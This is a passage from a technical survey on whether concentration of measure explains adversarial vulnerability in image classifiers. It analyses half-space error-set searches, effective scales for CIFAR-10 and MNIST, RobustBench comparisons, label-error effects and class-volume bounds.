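| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.20%, 10.70% | 1.35%, 8.28% |
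| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12.70%, 52.96% | 14.22%, 29.21% |

On CIFAR-10, they concluded that concentration could not account for the gap between 29 and 53 percent, so either better training was possible or some other factor limited robustness. On MNIST, they judged the network to be nearly as robust as possible at its error rate.

The MNIST conclusion does not follow. The floor on robust error is at most 8.28 percent but could be far lower, and only a lower bound on that floor could show that a network with 10.70 percent robust error is near its limit. The L2 results on MNIST give some reason for doubt. At a budget of 1.5, a network by Schott and colleagues erred on 1 percent of clean digits and 20 percent of attacked ones, while the search found an error set covering 1.08 percent of the digits that expanded to only 2.12 percent.

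### Searching with half-spaces

Prescott and colleagues replaced the boxes and balls with half-spaces, partly because these are the slowest-expanding sets for some Gaussian distributions. Half-spaces also make the arithmetic simple. Let the error set be all images x with w·x + b ≤ 0, where the vector w gives each pixel value a weight and has Euclidean length 1. The Lp distance from an image outside the set to the nearest point in it is exactly

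(w·x + b)/‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Under L2, q is 2 and the divisor is 1. Under L∞, q is 1 and the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, because the attacker does best by shifting every pixel value with a non-zero weight by the full budget in whichever direction lowers w·x. The expansion is therefore another half-space, w·x + b ≤ ε‖w‖_q. Measuring it only requires counting the images that satisfy this inequality.

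A half-space expands slowly only if images vary widely along its direction w relative to ‖w‖_q. Under L∞, wide variation conflicts with keeping this norm small. For CIFAR-10, a w of unit Euclidean length has ‖w‖₁ = 1 if it depends on a single pixel value and about 55 if it weights all 3,072 equally. Overall brightness varies widely between images, but an L∞ attacker can also change it by a large amount.

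To find a compromise, the search starts with the principal components of the dataset, the perpendicular directions that successively capture the most variance. It then moves each component towards a single pixel by raising its weights to higher and higher powers, keeping their signs and rescaling the vector to length 1. For example, weights of 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.87 and 0.49 after squaring and rescaling. For each candidate direction, the search sets b so that the half-space holds a share α of the images, then counts the images in the expansion. It keeps the best result across all directions.

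Prescott and colleagues first tested the search on 30,000 synthetic points from a Gaussian distribution with 784 independent coordinates, for which the exact floor is known. With a standard deviation of 1, an L∞ budget of 1 and an error rate of 50 percent, the floor is 84.13 percent, and the search returned 84.18 percent. At an error rate of 5 percent, the floor is 25.95 percent. The search found a half-space of 5.20 percent that expanded to 26.37 percent, which is slightly above the floor because the half-space was slightly larger than 5 percent.

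The box method did very badly on the same points. At the 5 percent setting, its error set expanded from 6.21 to 89.75 percent. At the 50 percent setting, every set it found expanded to include all of the points.

Half-spaces have an advantage in this test because they are the right shape for Gaussian data, but the search still has to find the right direction. The best direction depends on one coordinate, whereas the principal components of a Gaussian sample have essentially random directions, with ‖w‖₁ of about 22. An attacker with a budget of 1 could move about 22 standard deviations along one of these components and reach every point. The search gets close to the right answer only when it raises the weights to higher powers.

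The next table shows the results for the image datasets under L∞. Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale images of clothing in the same format as MNIST, and SVHN contains colour photographs of house numbers. As before, each entry gives the percentage of held-out images in the error set, followed by the percentage in its expansion.

| Dataset | L∞ budget | Boxes (2019) | Half-spaces (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
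| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.23 → 3.64 | 1.22 → 1.35 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 1.11 → 5.89 | 1.24 → 1.52 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15 → 7.24 | 1.25 → 1.75 |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 1.21 → 9.92 | 1.27 → 1.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.72 → 8.13 | 5.14 → 5.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 6.05 → 13.66 | 5.22 → 5.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94 → 18.13 | 5.22 → 6.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28 → 28.83 | 5.19 → 7.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 5.92 → 11.56 | 5.33 → 6.04 |
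| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 6.00 → 14.82 | 5.34 → 6.82 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 6.13 → 18.87 | 5.24 → 8.01 |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 8.83 → 10.17 | 5.23 → 5.56 |

(For Fashion-MNIST at 0.3, Prescott and colleagues quote the older result as 17.46 percent, but that is the value on the training images.)

At the benchmark budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the cap fell from 18.13 to 6.28 percent. For a classifier with 5 percent error, a concentration bound can therefore prove at most 1.3 additional percentage points of robust error. The half-space expands only a little less than a very simple error set. If a classifier's errors depended on one Gaussian pixel value with a standard deviation of 0.25, they would expand from 5.22 to about 6.7 percent.

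The new MNIST result overturned the earlier conclusion about Madry and colleagues' network. At nearly the same clean error rate, the upper bound on the minimum robust error fell from 8.28 to 1.75 percent, so the network's robust error of 10.70 percent is at least six times that minimum.

A budget as large as 0.3 forces very little extra error, probably because digits are almost black and white. For example, a classifier might err only when one particular pixel near the edge of the image is brighter than 0.7, which might happen in 1 percent of digits. An attacker could then reach the error set only from digits in which that pixel is already above 0.4. Few digits have an intermediate grey at that spot, so the set would hardly expand.

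### How reliable the caps are

Prescott and colleagues identify three sources of the gap between a measured value and the true minimum: half-spaces may be the wrong shape, the search may miss the best half-space, and the sample may misrepresent the distribution. The first two can only make the measured value too high. Sampling error could make it too low, so the argument that the bounds are vacuous depends on keeping that error small.

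The paper's general guarantee is of no use for this purpose. It states that with m images of n pixel values each, the measured and true minimum over all half-spaces agree to within δ, in both error rate and expansion, with probability at least

1 − 32·exp((n + 1)·log(m + 1) − mδ²/32).

For n = 3,072 and δ = 0.01 (one percentage point), this probability is positive only if m exceeds about 23 billion. With m = 30,000 images, δ would have to be about 5.8, which is meaningless for a quantity between 0 and 1. The guarantee is weak because it must hold for every half-space at once, including the one whose share of the sample is furthest from its true probability.

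The held-out images give much stronger evidence. Prescott and colleagues split each dataset in half, searched one half and measured the result on the other. Once the half-space is fixed, its share of the held-out images is an ordinary sample proportion, whose sampling error does not depend on the number of dimensions. For 6.28 percent of 30,000 images, the standard error is 0.14 percentage points, close to the standard deviation of 0.13 that the group observed over five random splits. The increase from 5.22 to 6.28 percent has a standard error of only 0.06 points, because it depends only on the images in the expansion but outside the error set. For the 1.75 percent on MNIST, the standard error is about 0.07 points. Sampling errors this small could not explain these results if the lowest possible robust error were 10 percent, let alone if it were near the robust error of trained networks.

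The 2019 figures are slightly less reliable because Mahloujifar and colleagues chose the number of boxes or balls that performed best on the test images, which favours a low result. The bias is probably small, since the standard error of the 18.13 percent figure is about 0.4 points on 10,000 test images. Overfitting had a much larger effect, as the boxes that gave 18.13 percent on the test images gave 13.69 percent on the training images.

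The caps are too high because the distance formula, as a simplification, lets the attacker move pixel values below 0 or above 1, which a real attacker cannot do. Some images counted as part of the expansion may therefore be out of reach.

The classifier that attains a cap is still the artificial one with the true labels built in, and training might never produce anything like it. Zhang and Evans illustrate this in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* with two classes, each a Gaussian cluster. The slowest-expanding error set lies at the far end of one cluster, away from the boundary between the classes. Even a simple nearest-neighbour rule would classify those inputs correctly, whereas trained classifiers tend to err near the boundary.

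This is a good reason not to treat 93.7 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as an achievable target. It does not make the bounds any stronger, because a theorem about all classifiers with 5 percent error must also hold for artificial ones, and concentration of measure includes no assumption about learning that would exclude them.

### Later measurements and larger images

Zhang and Evans also remeasured CIFAR-10 with error sets of a different shape, using unions of hypercubes for L∞ and unions of balls for L2. They searched for the sets on half of the 10,000 test images and measured them on the other half. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, an error set of 4.76 percent expanded to 7.64 percent. At an L2 budget of 0.5, a set of 5.41 percent expanded to 6.49 percent, and at 1.5, three times the benchmark budget, a set of 5.67 percent expanded to only 8.18 percent. These figures are less precise than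 those for half-spaces because they come from only 5,000 images, but they show that the low caps do not depend on half-spaces and that the 18.13 percent from 2019 came from a poor search.

The same paper compares the cap with the best robust network then on the leaderboard of Croce and colleagues. At that network's clean error rate of about 8 percent, concentration can make a robust error of at most about 10 percent unavoidable at 8/255. The attack added 26 points to the network's error, of which concentration can account for at most 2.

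Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead derived a lower bound on how far error sets must expand in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020). Their bound applies to artificial images, which a neural network generates from Gaussian random numbers. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor L, the Gaussian inequality also holds for its images, with L in place of the standard deviation. One of their generators produced images in ten ImageNet classes, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Most of their estimates of L for individual classes were between 10 and 15.

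For classifiers that err on 15 percent of these images, the bound capped robust accuracy at 83.5 percent for an L2 budget of 1 and 80.0 percent for a budget of 3. The best network the researchers trained reached 68.5 and 27.8 percent. The derived lower bound on adversarial error is therefore also only slightly above the ordinary error rate. The true bound may be even lower, because the researchers estimated L from random samples, which tend to miss the greatest stretching and so make the bound look too high.

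Zhang and Evans co-authored all four of these papers, and no other group appears to have published a replication. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, repeats the finding that there is a gap between the estimated limits and the best models' robustness, but does not measure it again. The half-space result would be easy to check, since this only requires multiplying each image by a fixed vector of weights and counting.

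There also appears to be no measurement of the concentration function for photographs of ImageNet size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues noted in June 2026 that the existing estimates covered only low-resolution images. They shrank high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes, but measured a different quantity, the share of the space of possible images that each class occupies. This share falls exponentially as resolution rises. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023), Pal and colleagues also use the term concentration, but they mean that a class occupies a tiny volume. This property has nearly the opposite implication, since they prove that a robust classifier can exist only if the data have it.

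Simple error sets indicate the probable result of a measurement on ImageNet. Under L∞, a half-space defined by a threshold on one pixel value expands by the same amount at every resolution. If that value is roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.25, an error set of 5 percent expands to 5.7 percent at the ImageNet budget of 4/255. Real pixel values are not Gaussian, but for every such error set to expand to 10 percent, a further 5 percent of photographs would need to fall within four brightness steps of the threshold, whichever pixel was chosen.

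Under L2, higher resolution weakens the bound. Suppose a classifier misclassifies the 5 percent of photographs with the lowest average brightness. If each photograph has 150,528 pixel values, an attacker with an L2 budget of 3 can change the average by at most 3/√150,528, or 0.008 (about two brightness steps). If average brightness varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error set expands to about 5.8 percent. At 32 × 32 pixels, the same budget could change the average by 0.054, and the set would expand to about 13 percent.

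## Which error rates would make the bounds informative

The published searches measured how far error sets of about 1 and 5 percent expand. To see whether a higher error rate would make the bounds informative, we can choose a robust error and calculate the lowest error rate on clean images at which the geometry forces a robust error that high.

### Inverting the floor

In a space with effective scale s, the floor is Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/s). Setting the floor equal to a target robust error r and solving for α gives

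α = Φ(Φ⁻¹(r) − ε/s).

This is the lowest error rate at which the bound forces a robust error of r. The term Φ⁻¹(r) converts r into a position on the standard normal curve, which is 0 for 50 percent and −0.67 for 25 percent. The ratio ε/s is the attacker's budget in effective scales, which is how far along the curve an attacker can push the error set's boundary. Subtracting it from Φ⁻¹(r) gives the position where the boundary must start, and Φ converts that position back into a probability. An error rate of 2.3 percent forces a robust error of 50 percent if the budget is two effective scales, but if the budget is a tenth of an effective scale, the classifier must already err on 46 percent of clean inputs for the bound to force the same robust error.

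The formula also limits how far the floor can rise above the error rate α. The gap is greatest when the boundary moves from −ε/2s to +ε/2s, where it equals 2Φ(ε/2s) − 1, or about 0.4ε/s for small budgets. If the budget ε is a tenth of the effective scale s, the floor is therefore at most 4 percentage points above α, whatever the value of α.

### The effective scale of CIFAR-10

If an error set of probability α expands to β at budget ε, the matching scale is

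s = ε/(Φ⁻¹(β) − Φ⁻¹(α)).

The scales in the next table do not appear in Prescott and colleagues or Mahloujifar and colleagues, but are calculated here from their published percentages. In the L∞ search at 8/255, for example, the error set grew from 5.22 to 6.28 percent, which corresponds to moving from −1.624 to −1.532 on the normal curve. Dividing 8/255, or 0.0314, by the difference of 0.092 gives a scale of 0.34.

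| Dataset and norm | Budget | Expansion (%) | Effective scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 2/255 | 5.14 → 5.28 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 4/255 | 5.22 → 5.68 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 8/255 | 5.22 → 6.28 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 16/255 | 5.19 → 7.34 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 (balls) | 0.2453 | 5.16 → 5.53 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 (balls) | 0.4905 | 5.14 → 5.83 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 (balls) | 0.9810 | 5.12 → 6.56 | 7.9 |
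| MNIST, L∞ | 0.3 | 1.25 → 1.75 | 2.3 |
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.4 | 1.27 → 1.98 | 2.3 |

If the images expanded exactly as a Gaussian distribution does, the scale would be the same at every budget. Doubling the benchmark budgets on CIFAR-10 hardly changes the scale, so the Gaussian curve fits reasonably well in that range. It fits less well at 2/255, where the scale is 0.60. Sampling error makes the L∞ scale at 8/255 uncertain by about 6 percent and the L2 scale at 0.4905 uncertain by about 12 percent.

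These scales are more likely to be too small than too large, because a better search could find sets that expand more slowly. Under L2, the half-spaces that Mahloujifar and colleagues used for comparison already give scales of 8.4 at a budget of 0.4905 and 9.5 at 0.981. A larger scale would weaken the bounds further.

At 5 percent error, the CIFAR-10 scales imply a median radius of 0.56 in L∞, about 18 times the benchmark budget, and 13 in L2, about 26 times the budget. Both figures are unreliable because they assume that the Gaussian curve continues far beyond the measured budgets. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can turn any photograph into a uniform grey square, so a radius of 0.56 has no practical meaning. On MNIST, the same extrapolation gives a median radius of about 5 at 1 percent error, which is impossible because no two images differ by more than 1 in L∞. The curve must fail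 somewhere between 0.4, the largest measured budget, and 1.

The scale of 2.3 on MNIST also exceeds 0.5, the largest standard deviation a pixel value between 0 and 1 can have. It is probably this large because few pixels are intermediate greys, and it describes only the expansion of small error sets at the budgets tested.

### Required error rates at an L2 budget of 0.5

The next table keeps the budget at the CIFAR-10 benchmark limit and varies the target robust error. Each entry is the clean error rate at which the bound reaches that target.

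| Input distribution | Effective scale | 10% robust error | 25% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 0.25 in every direction | 0.25 | 0.05% | 0.37% | 2.3% | 24% |
| Uniform cube | 0.40 | 0.56% | 2.7% | 10.5% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10, from the measured expansion | 7.9 | 8.9% | 23% | 47.5% | 89% |

The Gaussian row is exact. The cube row comes from a loose lower bound on robust error, so a smaller error rate may be enough. For a target of 50 percent, the required error rate is between 4.2 and 10.5 percent. It can't be below 4.2 percent because an error set holding the darkest 4.2 percent of the cube expands to only half of it. The required rate for CIFAR-10 may be higher than the row shows, because the scale comes from sets that may not be the slowest to expand.

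On Gaussian data, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of 2.3 percent must fail on half of its inputs under attack. For the bound to guarantee the same failure rate on CIFAR-10, a classifier would need to mislabel 47.5 percent of clean images. The bound would then add only 2.5 points, which is the most it can add at any error rate. Under L∞ perturbations of 8/255, the maximum is 3.7 points, at an error rate of about 48 percent.

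The CIFAR-10 row extrapolates from error sets of 5 percent to much larger ones, which nobody appears to have measured. A rough check for L∞ does not need to assume a Gaussian curve. Suppose that an error rate of 40 percent forced a robust error of 50 percent at 8/255. Then if all photographs were ranked by the brightness of any one pixel, at least 10 percent of them would have to fall within the eight brightness steps just above the darkest 40 percent. If that pixel's brightness were spread evenly over its range, only 3 percent would. Some pixels may have unusual distributions, but one pixel with a fairly even spread is enough to keep the floor on robust error low.

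### Why CIFAR-10 differs so much from the Gaussian example

Under L2, the effective scale of a Gaussian distribution is its standard deviation along the leading principal component, the direction in which it spreads most. In the isotropic example, the standard deviation is 0.25 in every direction. The CIFAR-10 scale is 32 times larger.

Ordinary differences in brightness could account for it. If the leading component were overall brightness, a standard deviation of 7.9 along it would correspond to a standard deviation of 7.9/√3,072, or 0.14, in an image's average pixel value, which is a plausible difference between dark and light photographs. If each pixel value also has a standard deviation of 0.25, the total variance is 192, and a component with a variance of 62 would hold about a third of it. The rest would be spread over the other 3,071 directions and would not strengthen the bound. Anyone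 with the dataset could test this by computing the leading component's variance. If its square root were far from 7.9, that would mean the tails of the distribution, rather than its overall spread, control how slowly error sets expand.

The contrast disappears under L∞. At 8/255, the error rate needed to force 50 percent robust error is 45 percent for the isotropic Gaussian, 47 percent by the cube bound and 46 percent for CIFAR-10. The brightness direction is of little use here because its standard deviation of 7.9 and sum of absolute weights of about 55 would give it an effective L∞ scale of only 0.14, compared with 0.34 for the half-space that the search found.

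### Current classifiers and their floors

An undefended CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard can be compared with the half-space from the L∞ search without extrapolation, because both have a clean error rate of 5.22 percent. At 8/255, the network's error rises to 100 percent, while the half-space expands to 6.28 percent. Almost 94 points of the network's robust error are therefore not due to concentration.

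The best ordinary classifiers make far fewer mistakes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the highest published accuracies for networks trained without defences as 99.50 percent on CIFAR-10 and 91.0 percent on ImageNet. At the corresponding CIFAR-10 error rate of 0.5 percent, the estimated floor is 0.65 percent in L∞ at 8/255 and 0.60 percent in L2 at 0.5. The bound was already weak and is weaker still at this error rate, even though these classifiers are not robust.

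Networks trained to resist attack give a fairer test. A convolutional network trained with 300 million synthetic images led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking in April 2026. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports slightly better results for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. For ImageNet, the strongest of the four robust classifiers tested in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) is a transformer called Swin-L. RobustBench does not rank MNIST models, so the MNIST row uses the 2018 network by Madry and colleagues.

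| Classifier and budget | Clean error | Error under attack | Estimated floor | Clean error needed to explain the attacked error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255: RobustBench leader | 6.3% | 26.3% | 7.5% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255: Wu and colleagues | 4.2% | 25.0% | 5.1% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5: earlier RobustBench leader, quoted by Wu and colleagues | 4.5% | 15.0% | 5.1% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5: Wu and colleagues | 3.0% | 13.9% | 3.5% | 13% |
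| MNIST, L∞ 0.3: Madry and colleagues | 1.2% | 10.7% | 1.7% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255: Swin-L | 20.3% | 37.7% | 22% | 35% |

The last two columns use the inversion formula with the scales estimated above. No measured scale exists for ImageNet, so that row assumes an error set that depends on one Gaussian pixel value with a standard deviation of 0.25. The ImageNet accuracy figures come from a sample of 1,000 images, so the error under attack is uncertain by about three percentage points.

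In every row, the clean error needed to explain the attacked error is almost as high as the attacked error. Concentration could explain the RobustBench leader's result at its actual error rate only if the L∞ scale of CIFAR-10 were 0.035, a tenth of the estimate. Every pixel value would then have to vary across photographs as though its standard deviation were at most about nine brightness steps.

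The leaderboard also shows how little the clean error rate determines. Four of its CIFAR-10 networks have clean error rates between 6.2 and 6.4 percent:

| Entry on RobustBench | Clean error | Error under attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader in April 2026 | 6.32% | 26.3% |
| Stable neural ODE | 6.27% | 35.8% |
| Decision-boundary dynamics | 6.31% | 36.1% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 6.21% | 99.7% |

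If these networks were near the limit set by concentration, their attacked errors would be almost equal, as they were in Gilmer and colleagues' experiment with two concentric spheres. On CIFAR-10, training can change the attacked error by more than 70 percentage points while barely changing the clean error.

Defences that work usually raise the clean error. Bunzel compared 96 CIFAR-10 networks trained for robustness at 8/255 with ordinary networks, matching architectures exactly where possible and approximately otherwise. The robust networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images. They were also much less vulnerable to attack, even though their higher clean error slightly raised the concentration floor on their error under attack. The ordinary networks' errors under attack were far above that floor, so robust training could reduce them even as the floor rose.

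An experiment by Wu and colleagues provides a further check. They trained a smaller transformer on different mixtures of real and synthetic CIFAR-10 images and attacked it with a 40-step search. With real images alone, the network erred on 22.8 percent of clean images and 43.2 percent under attack. With 90 percent synthetic images, it erred on 5.6 and 26.2 percent. The better data reduced both errors by about 17 points, so the gap between them was about 20 points in both cases, though it reached 26 for intermediate mixtures. On the estimated L∞ scale, concentration could account for about 3 points of the gap with real images alone and 1 point with 90 percent synthetic images.

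### Whether the attacked errors are accurate

An attack can miss adversarial examples, so measured robust errors are usually too low. On RobustBench, the MeanSparse network had an accuracy of 75.28 percent under the standard attack, which would have put it first, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10 percent. The stable neural ODE in the table also fell from 71.28 to 64.20 percent under a stronger attack. Wu and colleagues used only the standard attack, so a stronger one might lower their result too. Such corrections widen the gap that concentration would have to explain.

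Some attacks change what the image shows, which creates a bias in the other direction. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work that found CIFAR-10 robustness levelling off near 90 percent as models and datasets grow, partly because some attacked images also fool people. Under the error-region definition, a classifier that follows such a change is not making a mistake. But even if we excuse the RobustBench leader for 10 percentage points of attacked error, which is generous, the remaining 16.3 percent would still require a clean error of 14 percent, more than twice the actual rate.

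### How well the error rate itself is known

The α in the theorem is the true error rate over the whole input distribution. A test score estimates it, and some test labels are wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular datasets, and human reviewers confirmed 51 percent of the flagged labels as errors. The estimated label error rate averaged at least 3.3 percent over the ten test sets and was at least 6 percent for the ImageNet validation set. MNIST had the lowest rate, 0.15 percent, according to a summary titled *labeling errors everywhere*.

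Wrong labels can make a classifier's measured error rate too high or too low. Suppose a classifier disagrees with a share m of the test labels, and a share λ of the labels is wrong. Its true error rate on those images then lies between |m − λ| and m + λ. If m is larger than λ, the lower end applies when the classifier gives the true label on every mislabelled image, because a share λ of the images is then wrongly counted as mistakes. The upper end applies when it reproduces every wrong label, because those mistakes go uncounted and all of its disagreements are real mistakes. Wrong labels can also change how classifiers rank, and some smaller networks outperformed larger ones on the corrected test sets.

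For the best ImageNet classifier, m is 9 percent. If λ is 6 percent, the true error rate could be anywhere from 3 to 15 percent, and a higher λ would widen the range. This uncertainty is a serious problem for measuring the classifier's accuracy, but it matters little for the concentration bound. With the one-pixel error set used above, the floor at 4/255 is at most 3.5 percent if the true error rate is 3 percent, and at most 16.5 percent if it is 15 percent. The attack doesn't have to add more than 1.5 points in either case.

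In a strongly concentrated space, uncertainty about the true error rate would matter. If a digit classifier disagrees with 0.2 percent of the labels on a test set in which 0.15 percent are wrong, its true error rate lies between 0.05 and 0.35 percent. If the inputs were Gaussian with equal spread in every direction and the perturbation budget were two standard deviations, the lower bound on adversarial error would be 10 percent at the lower rate and 24 percent at the higher one. With the concentration measured on MNIST and an L∞ budget of 0.3, the corresponding bounds would be about 0.1 and 0.5 percent.

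An error rate also applies only to a particular distribution of inputs. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked people to choose between the two proposed labels. On images from the pairs that included it, each of the four classifiers matched individual people's choices only about half the time, which is about chance. Such images are too rare among ordinary photographs to contribute much to α. A bound for another distribution, such as generated images or photographs with random noise, needs that distribution's own error rate and effective scale.

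Finally, the size of a test set limits how precisely it can measure very small error rates. A classifier with a true error rate of α gets all N independent test images right with probability (1 − α)^N, which falls below 5 percent once α exceeds about 3/N. A perfect score on 10,000 correctly labelled images, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set, is therefore consistent at 95 percent confidence with any error rate from zero to about 0.03 percent, and the floor vanishes if the rate is zero.

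In the Gaussian example with σ = 0.25 and an L2 budget of 0.5, an undetected error rate of 0.03 percent would imply a robust error of at least 7.6 percent. To bring this lower bound below 1 percent with the same confidence, a classifier would have to label about 400,000 test images without a mistake. On CIFAR-10, with its L2 scale of 7.9, the same undetected error rate would give a lower bound of only about 0.04 percent.

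## Bounds that do not need the classifier to make errors

The bounds discussed so far do not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, because its error set is empty. Other theorems start from the classes instead of the errors. Any classifier that uses more than one label has boundaries between its labels. If a class is spread widely enough over the input space, most of its images must lie near a boundary, even if the classifier labels all of them correctly.

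These theorems need a different definition of an adversarial example, because a perfect classifier has none under the error-region definition. Shafahi and colleagues count an attack as successful when the new label differs from the true class of the original image. This is the corrupted-instance definition, although Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe it as prediction change. The optimal-transport bounds below also use the corrupted-instance definition, while the bound for generated images uses prediction change. Under either definition, an attacker who is allowed to turn an image of a cat into one of a dog defeats even a perfect classifier, so these bounds matter only when the attacker's budget is too small for such a change.

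### Classes spread over the cube

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube of volume 1. Suppose that the probability density of one class is nowhere above U (a uniform distribution has U = 1), and that the classifier gives this class's label to at most half of the cube. Then the share of the class that is misclassified, or that an attacker with L2 budget ε can push to another label, is at least

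1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The proof expands the set of points that receive any other label. This set fills at least half of the cube, so by the earlier comparison with a Gaussian, its expansion has a volume of at least Φ(√(2π)ε). An image of the class is safe only if it lies outside the expansion, so the safe points have a volume of at most 1 − Φ(√(2π)ε), which is less than exp(−πε²)/(2πε). The probability that an image drawn from the class is safe is at most U times this bound. The theorem that Shafahi and colleagues printed has 2π in the exponent where their proof gives π, an error that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected.

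The half-cube condition is mild, since at most one label can occupy more than half of the cube, but the condition on U is very restrictive. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the subtracted term is 0.145U, so the bound is positive only if U is below 6.9. Using the exact Gaussian tail raises this limit to 9.5. If the classifier assigns only a tenth of the cube to the class, the limit rises to about 178.

Real classes easily exceed such limits. If eight particular pixel values are always above one half in a class, and the class is otherwise uniform, its density is 2⁸, or 256. A class of 3,072-value images that avoided the brightest 1 percent of the range at every pixel would have a density of at least about 26 trillion.

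The same formula covers L∞, where the bound is even weaker. At 8/255 the bound is negative for every class, including a uniform one. The exact tail gives a positive bound only when U is below 2.1, again assuming that the class occupies at most half of the cube.

Shafahi and colleagues also proved a weaker theorem, which guarantees only that at least one image in the class has an adversarial example. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the theorem applies only if the class occupies at least 23 percent of the cube.

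They anticipated the objection that natural images might lie on a lower-dimensional surface, which would make U infinite. To avoid this, they add uniform noise to every pixel, so that the class fills a positive volume, and then attack the noisy images. This makes U finite, but with noise of up to 8/255 in 3,072 pixel values, it can still be as large as about 16 to the power 3,072.

### How little of the cube real classes fill

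Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of real image classes in 2026. They used three collections: photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed), photographs of food (Food-30), and images that a classifier must attribute to one of ten image generators (ResynthDB). For each class they computed the principal components and enclosed all the images in a box aligned with them. The volume of the box is the product of the class's ranges along all n components. They summarised it as

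λ = −ln(volume)/n,

so that the box has volume exp(−λn). A λ of 0.80 means that the sides of the box have a geometric mean of exp(−0.80), or 0.45.

Averaged over the VegSeed classes, λ was 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96. The volume of the average box therefore falls from about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ to about 10⁻³⁴⁹⁴². A class confined to a small volume must have a high density somewhere, so U is at least exp(λn). With U this large, the bound starts to bind only when πε² is about λn, at a radius of √(λn/π).

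| Dataset | λ at 32 × 32 | L2 radius where the bound starts to bind | λ at 96 × 96 | L2 radius where the bound starts to bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 28 | 2.91 | 160 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 28 | 2.27 | 141 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 35 | 2.70 | 154 |

The diagonal of the cube, the greatest possible distance between two images, is 55 at 32 × 32 and 166 at 96 × 96. An attacker can turn any image uniform grey by moving it at most half the diagonal, which is 27.7 at the lower resolution and 83 at the higher one. Every radius in the table is larger than half the diagonal at its resolution, so the theorem guarantees adversarial examples only when the attacker can erase the image completely.

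Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that the bound is "meaningless" at the distortions real attacks need, because it falls below zero. With the VegSeed value of λ and an L2 budget of 0.5 on 32 × 32 images, the bound is about −10¹⁰⁶⁶.

The estimates of λ are rough. VegSeed has only 300 original images per class, but a box in 27,648 dimensions has zero volume unless it encloses more than 27,648 images. The group therefore made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals, which they describe as a numerical device rather than a faithful sample of the class. Even 30,000 independent images would be too few to measure the narrowest directions well. For Gaussian data, random-matrix theory implies that λ would be about 0.4 too high at 96 × 96, but only 0.03 too high at 32 × 32. Part of the rise in λ with resolution may therefore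 be an artefact, and having so few originals probably adds to it. However, a box also includes a lot of empty space around the images, which makes λ too low.

None of this could bring U below 6.9 at 32 × 32, because that would require λ to be below 0.0006, less than a thousandth of the smallest average in the table.

### When a robust classifier can exist

A vacuous bound leaves open whether a robust classifier exists. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal and colleagues give a necessary condition and a separate sufficient condition for one to exist. Both conditions concern how the data distribution concentrates on small-volume subsets of the input space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call this property localisation to avoid confusion with concentration of measure.

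If inputs are scaled to fit well inside a ball of radius 1 and some classifier has a robust error of at most δ at L2 budget ε, then at least one class must have at least 1 − δ of its probability in a set of volume at most C·exp(−nε), where C is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class. This is because the safe inputs of a class lie at least ε inside its region. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which relates the volume of a set to that of its expansion, trimming a margin of ε from a region of the unit ball leaves at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of its volume, which is less than exp(−nε).

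The budget here is a fraction of the ball's radius, so it can't be compared directly with 0.5 on the pixel scale. The inequality from the cube proof gives a comparable requirement in pixel units. If a classifier assigns at most half of the cube to a class, the images in that half that are safe at an L2 budget of 0.5 fill at most 10.5 percent of the cube. Robustness therefore requires nearly all of the class to fit into about a tenth of the cube. The VegSeed boxes meet this requirement, since their volume is more than a thousand orders of magnitude below the limit.

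Small volume is not sufficient for a robust classifier to exist, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Strong localisation is sufficient because it also requires the classes to be separated. Each class k must have at least 1 − δ of its probability in some set Sₖ, and at most γ within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier that assigns label k to every point within ε of Sₖ, except where these expanded sets overlap, then has robust error of at most δ + γ.

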